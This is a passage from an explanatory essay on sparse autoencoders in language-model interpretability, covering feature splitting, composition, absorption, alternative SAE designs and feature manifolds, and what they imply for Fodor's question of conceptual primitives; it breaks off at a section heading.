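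The theorem also does not require the features to be narrow. The list could include San Francisco as well as Alcatraz, and Peng and colleagues think it probably does include general features like San Francisco. In their explanation, the latents clustered around the Golden Gate Bridge mix a shared feature for the region with more specific ones. If so, the latents should spread apart once the SAE has enough capacity to represent the shared feature separately. Bricken and colleagues instead hold that the features are close together in the network itself, so the cluster should remain.

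Peng and colleagues tested their prediction on an embedding model, which turns a text into a single vector. The median cosine similarity between the directions of latents for prefixes such as "ab" and "ap" was 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in one with 131,072. This favours their explanation, at least for prefixes. But the larger SAE could also use twice as many latents per input, which may account for some of the change.

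### What the view implies for Fodor's question

If the conjecture is right, a network has a definite list of primitives, meaning representations that do not contain other representations as parts. These primitives are very numerous and specific. They might include digits in base64, "the" in machine-learning text, and individual landmarks in San Francisco. This is almost the reverse of the empiricist view that the primitives are few and sensory. A general representation of base64 would be the researcher's summary of the narrower ones rather than a part of them.

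Current dictionaries would contain only some of these primitives and would combine others. Whether a particular representation is primitive would then be underdetermined, meaning that one answer is true but the evidence does not settle which. The view therefore provides the definite list that Fodor's 1981 argument needs and, like his conclusion, implies an enormous number of primitives. But a network acquires its features during training, so a long list would not by itself show that any of them were innate.

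### What would refute it

The conjecture can't be literally true of an SAE with an L1 penalty and an unlimited dictionary. Such an SAE could have a separate latent for every activation vector in its training data. Since a straight line is the shortest path between two points, no combination of several latents could reach the same vector with a lower penalty. If the encoder could pick the right latent each time, the dictionary with the lowest loss would be a useless list of those vectors. The idealised set must therefore be one that dictionaries reach before this point, when their latents match the differences the network uses.

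That version of the conjecture could be false. Latents might keep splitting indefinitely as dictionaries grow, with the new ones making less and less difference to the network's predictions. Very large dictionaries trained on the same activations might continue to differ in the latents they contain. Or a smaller number of general features might be enough to replace the narrow latents without changing the network's predictions, in which case the narrow latents would not be primitive.

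Peng and colleagues report that some broad latents disappear in medium-sized dictionaries and return in the largest ones, alongside narrower latents. If this also happens in language models such as Sonnet, a single correct list of features could still exist, but it would include broad features as well as the most specific ones.

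## The view that split features are combinations of simpler ones

Large dictionaries might contain narrow latents because the sparsity penalty rewards an SAE for merging simpler features. If so, the network's primitives are fewer and more general than the latents in a large dictionary. A latent for Albert Einstein could combine features for scientists, famous people and Germany, just as BACHELOR may combine UNMARRIED and MAN. The network would still have a definite list of primitives, but making the dictionary larger could lead researchers away from it.

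Demian Till made an early case for this view in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (2024). He argued that the L1 penalty may make latents represent common combinations of features instead of the individual features, and that the SAE may then miss some of the rarer features.

### How the penalty merges "blue" and "square"

Leask and colleagues illustrate the argument with colours and shapes. Suppose a network has a feature for each of three colours and each of three shapes, and every input is one coloured shape. A dictionary with six latents can reconstruct every input with one latent for the colour and one for the shape. A dictionary with nine latents can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square". This merging of independent features is called composition.

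The nine latents reconstruct the inputs no better than the six, but they incur a lower penalty. Suppose the feature directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the activation vector for a blue square is the sum of the blue and square directions. Two separate latents would each be active with strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 2 (before multiplying by λ). A combined latent has a decoder direction halfway between the two, also of length 1. Since the activation vector has length √2, the combined latent must be active with strength √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. A penalty on the number of active latents would also be lower for the combination, which uses one active latent instead of two.

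An SAE with only six latents can't reduce the penalty this way for every input, because six combinations would leave three kinds of coloured shape without a latent. In this example, the smaller dictionary contains the network's features and the larger one has latents for their combinations instead, which is the opposite of what the conjecture of a finest set implies. The possible reduction also grows with the number of properties. If each input had five independent properties with ten possible values each, 50 latents would be enough to reconstruct every input. But an SAE with a latent for each of the 100,000 combinations would reduce the penalty from 5 to √5, about 2.24.

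The argument is weaker when the features vary in strength. If the blue component is twice as strong as the square component, a single latent halfway between them leaves a squared error of at least 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is about 0.7 for the combined latent and 0.3 for two separate ones. With λ = 1, the combined latent again has a slightly lower loss. Composition is therefore most likely when features occur together in fixed proportions or when the penalty is large. The theorem by Peng and colleagues assumes varied strengths, which excludes fixed proportions.

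*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024), by Evan Anders and colleagues, describes a search for composition in one of Anthropic's toy models. The model had two hidden dimensions, and they adapted it so that each data vector combined several features. A reader objected that the paper's intended features were not the true features of the first dataset, and Anders agreed that the SAE "isn't really learning 'composed features'" there. The reader made a similar objection to the second dataset, whose points were spread evenly over a square, arguing that the principal directions of a square are its diagonals and not its sides.

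In another exchange, a reader suggested that the SAE had succeeded. Anders replied that he had counted the result as a failure because he assumed an SAE should recover the known underlying features. Researchers know these features in a toy model because they chose them, but nobody knows a language model's features in advance, so researchers need further evidence about the network to show that a latent is a combination.

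Some of the merging may come from a poor choice of sparsity. An SAE that can use only one latent per input has to represent a blue square with a combined latent, but one that can use two could instead use separate latents for blue and square. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that SAEs learn incorrect features when their L0, the average number of active latents, is wrong, and that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. Its method for choosing L0 finds the correct value in toy models. In language models, the method chooses the same L0 at which a few latents best predict known properties of the text. If the paper is right, researchers could avoid some incorrect latents by adjusting L0, without changing the dictionary size.

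### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no other set would do as well), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). To test for completeness, they developed SAE stitching, which moves latents from one SAE into another. They applied it to their eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small and to two for Google's Gemma 2 2B, which have 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

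Because an SAE's reconstruction is a sum, one can add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measure the error again. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE was probably already reconstructing the same thing, which the sum now counts twice. There are too many combinations to test them all, so Leask and colleagues sorted the larger SAE's latents by their highest cosine similarity to any decoder direction in the smaller SAE. For GPT-2 Small, they called latents below 0.7 "novel" and those above it "reconstruction latents". For Gemma, the threshold was 0.4.

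The threshold separates the two groups only roughly, judging by the results in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the work by Bussmann and Leask. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 counted as novel relative to the smallest. Adding them one at a time lowered the error in 628 cases, or 96 per cent. But 281 of the 879 reconstruction latents, or 32 per cent, also lowered the error. Bussmann and Leask describe the threshold as somewhat arbitrary.

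The latent for "make sure" is a clear example of a novel latent. Its closest match in the smallest dictionary has a cosine similarity of only 0.35. The smaller SAE's average error is 0.59 higher on tokens where this latent is active than on other tokens, while the difference is 0.29 for the SAE that contains the latent. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10 per cent. The smallest dictionary therefore can't be a complete list of the network's primitives, even if its latents are simpler than those in larger dictionaries.

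The reconstruction latents support the idea of composition better. Leask and colleagues grouped them with similar latents in the smaller dictionary, then replaced the smaller dictionary's latents in each group with the reconstruction latents. The swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents but generally increased the error. The reconstruction latents therefore seem mainly to make the code sparser, as a "blue square" latent would. They include the latents that are similar to several in the smaller dictionary.

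However, the threshold could miss some combinations. An equal mixture of two directions at right angles has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each, just enough to count as a reconstruction latent, but an equal mixture of three has a similarity of 0.58 to each and would count as novel. Nearly all the novel latents lower the error, which is some evidence against this mistake, since a mixture of directions that the smaller SAE already reconstructs well should raise it. But an L1 penalty makes reconstructions too weak, so adding a partly redundant latent might still lower the error.

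Similarity cannot always distinguish composition from the conjecture of a finest set. In the comments on their post, Bussmann and Leask report that a weekday latent in the smallest dictionary splits into latents for individual days in the dictionary with 49,152 latents. The weekday latent is close to the average of the day latents. Like the cluster of base64 latents, this result fits both views. The days could share a general weekday feature, or they could be primitives that the small dictionary had to average.

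Bussmann and Leask also built larger dictionaries entirely from latents that were novel at each step, then retrained the decoder. One with 40,214 latents reconstructed activations better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. But these stitched dictionaries have many more latents active per token. One with 10,485 latents averages about 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288. A dictionary of simpler features should need more of them at a time, but an ordinary SAE would also reconstruct activations better if it were allowed more active latents.

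### The parts of the Einstein latent

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-SAE has 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and reconstructs each direction from about four of them on average.

The direction for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The direction for rugby includes meta-latents for sports, Ireland, and words starting with R. The direction for the Android operating system breaks down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

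These parts are things associated with Einstein or his name. They do not define him, since most of them would also fit another famous German scientist whose name starts with E. But a representation can have parts without being definable from them. If GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein out of these parts, the representation has structure and in that sense is not primitive.

Leask and colleagues checked whether the parts make sense together by asking GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, to match them to the right latent. They gave it descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and had it choose among descriptions of five latents. It was right 73 per cent of the time on a sample of 1,000, where guessing would give 20 per cent. The four wrong answers were random latents, so the general topic would often be enough to pick out the right one. GPT-4o-mini had also written each meta-latent's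 description from the latents that use it, including the one it later had to identify. Even without these problems, good scores on tests of this kind can mislead. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

Stronger evidence is that the meta-latents resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE with about as many latents, trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. So one can largely describe the latents in a large dictionary as sums of latents from a small one.

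Even this result does not quite rule out a finest set of features. If many narrow features lay in tight clusters, a small SAE and a meta-SAE could both learn the average direction of each cluster. But a latent typically uses several meta-latents, which is better evidence against simple clustering. The Einstein latent, for example, belongs with scientists, Germany and words starting with E, and no single cluster covers all three.

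The meta-SAE explains 55.47 per cent of the variance of the decoder directions. This is far above chance. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions would account for about 5 per cent of another random direction in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional space. But nearly half of the variance remains unexplained. If a latent's direction has length 1 and its meta-latents explain 55 per cent of its squared length, the explained part has length 0.74 and the remainder 0.67.

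The remainder could be further general features that the meta-SAE missed, since it had a limited dictionary and used only about four meta-latents at a time. It could be noise from training the original SAE. Or it could be something unique to Einstein that distinguishes him from other German scientists. The latent would then combine several general features with a specific primitive, and the network would need about as many primitives as the finest-set conjecture implies. Leask and colleagues do not determine which explanation is right. They say their methods do not identify canonical units, and that they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

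### Feature absorption

Merging can also leave gaps in a general latent. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent for words starting with S that fails to fire on "short" and "small" because latents for those particular words fire instead. Chanin and colleagues (2024) identified this problem in *A Is for Absorption* and called it feature absorption.

The arithmetic is the same as for the blue square. Suppose that the activation vector for "short" is the sum of a direction for words starting with S and a direction for the rest of what the network represents about the word, both of length 1. If a separate latent represents each direction, the penalty is 2. If the latent for "short" includes both directions and the general latent is inactive, the penalty is 1.41. The nine combinations of colour and shape needed three extra latents, but absorption needs none, because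 the dictionary has one general latent and one latent for "short" either way. Even a small dictionary can therefore reduce its penalty by absorption.

Jin and colleagues extend the calculation to partial absorption. Let z₁ be the strength of the general feature, z₂ the strength of the specific part, and α the share of the general feature that the specific latent takes over. For an input with both, the L1 penalty is

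(1 − α)z₁ + √((αz₁)² + z₂²)

This falls steadily as α rises from 0 to 1. When both strengths are 1, for example, it is 2 at α = 0, about 1.62 at α = 0.5, and about 1.41 at α = 1. Training similarly favors absorption in SAEs that keep only the k largest activations, because complete absorption leaves one latent active instead of two and frees a place for another. Dorrell's proof about hierarchies in optimal L1 dictionaries supports the same conclusion.

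Chanin and colleagues studied first letters because they could check the correct answer for every token. In many SAEs of different sizes and sparsities, they measured how often the latents for a letter fired on tokens that didn't start with it, and how often they missed tokens that did. To find absorption, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds a direction in the activations indicating a given letter. They used a second probe, restricted to a few latents, to pick out the latents that best detected the letter. They then looked for tokens on which these latents failed and a latent specific to the token fired instead.

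They found absorption in hundreds of SAEs, and changing the size or sparsity was not enough to remove it. Its frequency varies widely between language models. In ordinary SAEs with 65,536 latents, Jin and colleagues measured an average absorption rate of 19 per cent for Gemma 2 2B, 15 per cent for Meta's Llama-3-8B and 0.7 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

Absorption is better evidence for this view than the Einstein latent because researchers know the general property in advance and can look for it without an SAE. If a linear probe can detect the first letter of "short" from the activations while the latent for S is inactive, the network still has the information, so the gap is in the dictionary. A general feature can therefore exist without a reliable latent. But first letters are an unusually clear-cut case, and a successful probe does not show that the network uses the direction the probe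 finds.

### Recovering general and specific features together

If the penalty causes these problems, a different training method might recover the general features while keeping the specific ones. Matryoshka SAEs are the best-known attempt. Their latents have a fixed order, and training requires the first few to reconstruct the activations by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. If an early latent for S stopped firing on "short", the smallest group would reconstruct that token worse, because it cannot use later latents to make up for the loss.

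Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, developed the idea at about the same time as Bussmann and Nabeshima. They trained nested dictionaries of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. At every size, these reconstructed the activations better than ordinary SAEs and better than large SAEs with the less important latents removed. However, the latents left after this pruning were easier to interpret than the nested ones.

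Jin and colleagues instead add a penalty called C2R (cross-sample consistency regularization), which is computed over a batch of inputs. Each latent is paired with the latent whose decoder direction is most similar to its own. A latent's activation strengths across the batch form a vector, and the penalty for each pair is the sum of the two vectors' lengths multiplied by the squared cosine similarity of the decoder directions.

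To see why this discourages absorption, suppose a batch contains 100 tokens starting with S, five of them "short", and the general and specific parts both have strength 1.

| Arrangement | L1 penalty | Sum of the two lengths across the batch |
|---|---|---|
| The general latent fires on all 100 tokens, and the "short" latent adds only the specific part | 100 + 5 = 105 | √100 + √5 = 12.24 |
| The "short" latent takes over both parts | 95 + 7.07 = 102.07 | √95 + √10 = 12.91 |

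Absorption lowers the L1 penalty but raises the sum of the lengths. The general latent is already active on so many tokens that five more add little to its length. Multiplying by the similarity strengthens the effect, because without absorption the two decoder directions are at right angles and the C2R penalty is zero. The argument requires the general feature to be common or strong enough compared with the specific part. Jin and colleagues found that this condition held in 88.1 per cent of the absorption cases they checked.

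They compared C2R with an ordinary SAE, a Matryoshka SAE and OrtSAE, an earlier design that directly penalises similar decoder directions. All had 65,536 latents, with about 100 active per token. The results are averages over five training runs on Gemma 2 2B.

| Design | Absorption rate | Latents per first letter | Average similarity to the nearest latent | Preservation of the model's predictions (1 is perfect) |
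|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.333 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.187 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.104 | 0.9615 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.099 | 0.9628 |

All three alternatives greatly reduce absorption. The Matryoshka SAE reduces it most but preserves the model's predictions slightly less well. Peter and Søgaard found that it gave better reconstruction, but they used a different layer and a tenth as much training text. The results are much less informative about splitting, because even the ordinary SAE needs only about 1.1 latents per letter, and the uncertainty ranges for it and C2R overlap. First letters are therefore a poor test of whether a method prevents the sort of splitting that produced many latents for base64 or "the".

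*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the SAE itself. Each latent below the top level has a parent and can fire only when its parent fires. The first level must reconstruct the activations by itself, and each further level must improve the reconstruction when added to the levels before it. During training, the method periodically moves inactive latents to parents that seem to need more children.

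Cao and colleagues also show that firing together is not enough to establish a hierarchy. One of their latents fires mainly on expressions of time such as "today" and "morning". It was weakly active whenever a latent for political words such as "Republican" fired, so the political latent appeared to be its child. A third latent, which had no clear meaning, fired on 20 per cent of tokens and so looked like the parent of many unrelated latents. The researchers therefore trained a linear probe to find the direction of the child's concept. As a second condition, they required the decoder directions of both parent and child to be among the five most similar to the probe's direction.

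On GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents, Tree SAEs produced substantially more pairs that met both conditions than Matryoshka or ordinary SAEs. They were about as good as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and slightly worse on similarity between latents. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3 per cent of the time, so they seem to cover different cases. But their rigid structure leaves more latents that never fire than other designs do, and some parent-child pairs still fail the second condition.

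### Atoms or a tidier hierarchy

These methods recover more reliable general latents, but a general latent need not be a primitive. We can't tell from a dictionary with latents for both words starting with S and "short" whether the "short" latent is a combination of simpler features or has a component of its own. Tree SAEs also assume the structure we want to discover, since a child latent can't fire without its parent. Because each latent has only one parent, the tree could place Einstein under scientists or under Germany, but not both. It could still represent him by activating latents on separate branches, but the training doesn't require this.

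Jin and colleagues measure composition by the average similarity between latents and describe less similar latents as more atomic. This makes sense for the coloured shapes, where "blue square" and "blue circle" have a similarity of 0.5 and "blue" and "square" have a similarity of 0. But latents can be at right angles without being atomic. For example, a latent pointing halfway between "blue" and "square" and another pointing along the difference between them would have a similarity of 0, although neither would represent a colour or a shape. C2R and OrtSAE also penalise similarity during training, which partly explains their low scores.

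The measure is also biased towards one side of the dispute, because it would count closely packed features as evidence of composition. Bricken and colleagues proposed such features, for example those for full stops in different contexts, and a penalty on similarity might merge them or push them apart. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C2R could suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

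## The view that no single list of features is the right one

Someone who denies that a network has one correct list of features may mean only that no SAE finds such a list, so researchers should choose a dictionary to suit their purpose. This is a practical claim about SAEs, and it could be true even if the network has a definite set of primitives. A stronger, structural claim is that the network's representations are not a list of directions at all, so there is no such list for an SAE to find.

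### Choosing a dictionary for the task

Leask and colleagues defend the practical claim. They conclude from their stitching and meta-SAE experiments that no single dictionary size yields canonical units, so they advise researchers to try several sizes on their own task, such as detecting a property of a text or steering a model's output.

A researcher who wants to remove embedded files from a text collection needs a latent that fires on all base64, while one looking for messages hidden in base64 needs the latent for encoded text, which the smallest Anthropic dictionary lacks. Reconstruction error does not settle the choice, because it is lowest for the largest dictionary available. In the GPT-2 SAEs, it fell with every doubling of size, from 2.72 at 768 latents to 1.14 at 98,304. Leask and colleagues have no rule for finding the best dictionary size for a task.

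Even within a single dictionary, latents and human concepts need not match one to one. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as the set of inputs it applies to, and let several latents represent it jointly when they are all active. For instance, three latents might all fire on every tiger, while one of them also fires on cars. The sets of inputs that a dictionary can pick out in this way form a lattice, an ordering in which broader sets share fewer latents. A larger dictionary does not always help, because if the examples of one concept surround those of another, no number of latents firing together can pick out the outer concept alone. The framework describes how human concepts match the latents in a given dictionary, but does not test whether the network has units of its own.

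We can therefore infer little about primitives from the practical claim. A doctor and an insurer may sort the same patients into different groups without changing how many patients there are. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist and suggest looking for them with other methods. If such units exist, one list could still be correct, even though SAEs have failed to determine which.

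### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith works on interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) in his own name. He identifies two assumptions behind much SAE research that the structural claim disputes. The first, the strong linear representation hypothesis, is that a network only manipulates "atoms", meaning directions in activation space that each have a specific function. The second, the monosemanticity assumption, is that each atom stands for something a person can interpret on its own. If both are true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network.

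As Smith notes, either assumption could fail without the other. The assumption about directions matters more here, since a network could have a definite list of atoms even if nobody could put some of them into words. In *What is a Linear Representation?* (2024), Olah traces the idea that directions are the meaningful units to early work on word vectors, in which subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave "queen".

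### Days of the week on a circle

The best-known counterexample is a feature manifold, in which related things occupy positions along a curve. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found an example by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions and plotting what one group alone reconstructed. The days of the week appeared in order around a circle. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, a larger language model, both have circles for days and months, and GPT-2 also has one for the years of the twentieth century.

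A circle takes up two dimensions, but so do any two separate features. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature reducible if some choice of axes divides it into parts a and b in one of two ways:

- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture of parts that are never active together. Breeds of dog might be an example, if each has its own direction.

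A feature is irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into independent parts or shows it to be a mixture. Points spread evenly around a circle meet this definition. Whichever way the axes are turned, a point's position on one axis leaves at most two possible positions on the other, so the two positions are not independent. The circle is not a mixture either, because no straight line contains more than two of its points. Real activations never fit this definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close each group of latents came. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th.

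Mistral 7B also makes some use of its circle to complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and it gets 31 of 49 right. Engels and colleagues changed the position on the circle from one day to another and replaced the rest of the activation at the day's token with an average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circle but completes only 8 of the 49 prompts correctly, so finding a circle does not show that a network can calculate with it.

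### Why an SAE divides a circle into pieces

An SAE has to describe a circle with straight directions. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, are enough in principle. Opposite directions need separate latents because a latent's strength cannot be negative. But two of the four must be active at nearly every point, and an L1 penalty favors adding more.

Suppose the circle has radius 1 and the latents are evenly spaced, with an angle δ (in radians) between neighbours. Reconstructing a point exactly from its two nearest latents gives an average L1 penalty of tan(δ/2)/(δ/2), before multiplying by λ. If only one latent may be active, the reconstruction error can be as large as sin(δ/2).

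| Latents | Average L1 penalty, two active | Largest error, one active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.38 |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.13 |

Each piece added to the list helps less than the one before, but the circle can always be divided further. The pieces in a longer list are no more primitive than those in a shorter one, because a smooth circle has no natural boundaries between pieces.

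In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on such a circle. With more latents, the SAEs divided the circle into shorter arcs, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. They worry mainly that this uses up latents that could have represented rarer features. In their model, an SAE places its latents wherever they reduce the average loss most. If every feature needs just one latent, a dictionary of N latents finds the N most common features. A common manifold can take latents away from rarer features if the benefit of dividing it further shrinks slowly enough compared with the frequency of the remaining features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because a single manifold took up nearly all the other latents.

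Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way. When the points on their toy manifolds also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped dividing the manifolds early. The weekday feature varies in this way too, and Engels and colleagues describe its overall shape as more like a cone than a circle. An SAE may therefore divide the real feature less than it would divide a smooth circle.

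### When splitting is unavoidable

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, define splitting for any feature that occupies a subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin. They consider the feature's occurrences at a single strength and require a dictionary to reconstruct each one to within a fixed distance, using at most k active latents. The feature splits if even the smallest dictionary that does this needs more than k directions.

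They prove that if k is smaller than d, the number of directions N must satisfy

N ≥ C(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where C does not depend on ε. The reason is that any k directions span a region with only k dimensions, and it takes many such thin regions to come close to every point of something with more. For a circle with one active latent, halving the permitted error doubles this minimum. For a feature with six dimensions and one active latent, it multiplies the minimum by 32. If k is at least d, however, d directions can reconstruct the feature perfectly and it need not split.

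The theorem assumes that the feature fills at least a small patch of its subspace, and it applies only when few latents are available for that feature. An SAE with 40 active latents per token could easily use two for a circle, so the theorem does not imply that it must split the weekdays. Features with more dimensions are more vulnerable to splitting. In a test on artificial data, Dalili and Mahdavi cut the number of active latents from 64 to 32. The number of latents that accounted for most of a 16-dimensional feature rose from about 32 to about 647, while it stayed near 8 for a 4-dimensional feature.

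Another result applies to SAEs with enough active latents. If a dictionary already has d perpendicular directions that span the feature, adding any other direction in the same subspace lowers the L1 loss, as long as λ is not too large. The improvement from four latents to eight in the table above is an example. The proof assumes ideal activation strengths and points spread evenly in all directions, and it does not apply to SAEs that keep only the k largest activations.

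### The subspace as the unit

One could reply that these results only show that researchers have been counting the wrong things. If the days of the week form one two-dimensional feature, the plane they lie in can be the primitive unit, and it would make no sense to ask which directions within it are primitive. Engels and colleagues propose a similar hypothesis, that each activation vector is a sum of a few irreducible features that may each have several dimensions. The network would then still have a definite list of primitive features, made up of subspaces.

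Dalili and Mahdavi built an SAE on this principle. Its latents come in groups, and the sparsity limit restricts how many groups are active but not how many latents are active within each group, though a separate penalty discourages a group from using more dimensions than it needs. They prove that if the data contain a single feature spread evenly over a sphere in its subspace, and the groups are large enough, the best solution uses one group for the whole feature and recovers its subspace exactly.

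The GPT-2 experiment used 4,096 groups of six latents, with 20 groups active per token. It compared them with three designs with single latents, including Matryoshka SAEs, using the same total of 24,576 latents and 120 active per token.

| Measure | Groups | Best result with single latents |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation of the model's predictions | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Complete absorption of first letters (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
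| Average absorption for ten families of concepts (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in telling which member of a family is present | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| How well a description in words predicts activity | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The families include weekdays, months, colours and animals. A simple classifier could use either one group or up to six single latents to tell which member was present, which kept the comparison fair in size. The groups keep related information together much better, but they reconstruct activations somewhat less accurately and are somewhat harder to describe. In Mistral 7B, removing the activation's component in the subspace of one month group reduced the probability of a month name from 86.1 to 40.9 per cent. Removing the components in the subspaces of control groups left it above 84 per cent.

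If the reply is right, the weekday plane is a primitive and MONDAY is a position in it, so MONDAY is neither an item on the list nor a combination of items. Its two coordinates are not parts of it, because rotating the axes changes the coordinates but not the point.

### Where one subspace ends

A list of subspaces is definite only if there is a fact about where one subspace ends and another begins, and grouped SAEs have not yet established one. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions within its six dimensions. In Mistral 7B, eight groups respond to the names of months, though two contribute most. Researchers must also choose how many latents each group contains, and reducing the number from six to two raised the average absorption for families from 23.9 to 43.4 per cent. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that their proof does not extend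 to activations that contain several features at once, which is the case that matters for finding boundaries.

The definition of irreducibility might settle the boundaries in principle. A token that names a day does not usually name a month, so if days and months occupy different dimensions of the group, they form a mixture and count as separate features. But the definition depends on the text as well as the network, so the same network can have different features on different text. Suppose a network represents places by latitude and longitude. If the text is about places scattered evenly over a rectangular region, the two coordinates are independent and the feature is reducible. If the text is about towns around a lake, the coordinates trace a ring and the feature is irreducible. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and that in practice it gives only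 a degree of reducibility, which may be subjective.

The weekday circle may also be a poor example of a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues saw that the days formed clusters with nothing between them, though phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the representation slightly towards Sunday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) studied the gaps more closely, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, by moving the activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days, as one would expect if the days were seven separate states.

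They also checked whether the positions between days represent anything. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as phrases about the weather did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. When a prompt left it uncertain which of two days was meant, the activation usually stayed in line with one of them and moved towards the centre.

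On this evidence, each day behaves like a direction with a variable strength, measured from the centre of the circle, and an ordinary latent can represent that. Seven latents would represent all seven days, and further splitting would gain little. The measure that Engels and colleagues used for mixtures could hardly have distinguished seven such directions from an evenly filled circle. It finds the largest share of points close to any one straight line, and at their tolerance a perfect heptagon would score 0.29 and an evenly filled circle about 0.22. Seven directions in one plane are still an awkward list, because any three of them can cancel out if suitably weighted. The uniqueness theorem by Peng and colleagues does not cover such cases, so the same activation could have several equally sparse descriptions.

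Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays, being discrete, may be unusually likely to look like separate states, and they have not tested continuous properties such as colour. It is uncertain how reliably low sensitivity marks the states that a network actually uses. It is also unclear how common manifolds are, since Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret and could not tell whether this was a limit of their method. None of these studies shows that the splitting of base64 or "the" is related to a manifold.

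Smith takes the result of Engels and colleagues as evidence against the one-dimensional form of the hypothesis, and warns that people can always defend it by making the word "feature" vaguer. Replacing directions with subspaces need not make the word vague, but the definition must limit the number of dimensions. Without a limit, a list containing only the whole activation space would qualify, because every set of activations lies in that space.

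In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident, and that an objection about infinite recursion had probably always been fatal to versions of the hypothesis that include monosemanticity. In a type of argument familiar in philosophy, a system that could understand something only by representing it explicitly would also need to understand how to use that representation, which would require another, and so on. Some of what the system knows must therefore lie in how it processes its representations. This gives good reason to doubt that a catalogue of features, whether directions or subspaces, could describe everything a network does, but it leaves open whether the representations the network does have form a definite list.

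## Whether splitting ever stops

If a network has a finest set of features, splitting should end once a dictionary has a latent for each of them. But splitting could also end because of the sparsity penalty, the encoder or the choice of training text rather than the network itself, and the final set of latents would then be poor evidence of the network's primitives. Dorrell worked out where splitting ends in an ideal dictionary, one that minimizes the sum of reconstruction error and L1 penalty.

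### What an optimal latent must satisfy

In an optimal dictionary, no small change to the latents lowers the loss. From this, Dorrell derived a condition that relates the decoder directions of latents to when they fire. For two latents, d and e, that are sometimes off together, it comes to this:

1 − cos θ ≤ (highest strength of e while d is off) / (average strength of e on all the data)

Here θ is the angle between the two decoder directions. If d is "dog" and e is "labrador", the right-hand side is zero, because every labrador is a dog and so "labrador" never fires while "dog" is off. The condition then holds only if cos θ is 1, which would make the two directions identical. At any other angle, an optimal dictionary cannot contain both latents.

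The reason is that tilting the labrador latent's direction slightly towards "dog" lets it take over some of the dog component. As in the earlier calculation of partial absorption, this lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction. In a strict hierarchy, "labrador" never fires without "dog", so nothing limits the tilt. If it sometimes did, the tilt would add an unwanted dog component in those cases, which the dog latent could not remove because its strength cannot be negative.

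Latents that never fire together can pass the test, and both splitting and absorption produce such latents. Splitting replaces a "dog" latent with one for each breed, while absorption turns it into a latent for all dogs except labradors. Dorrell therefore regards absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

### Tests on GPT-2 Small

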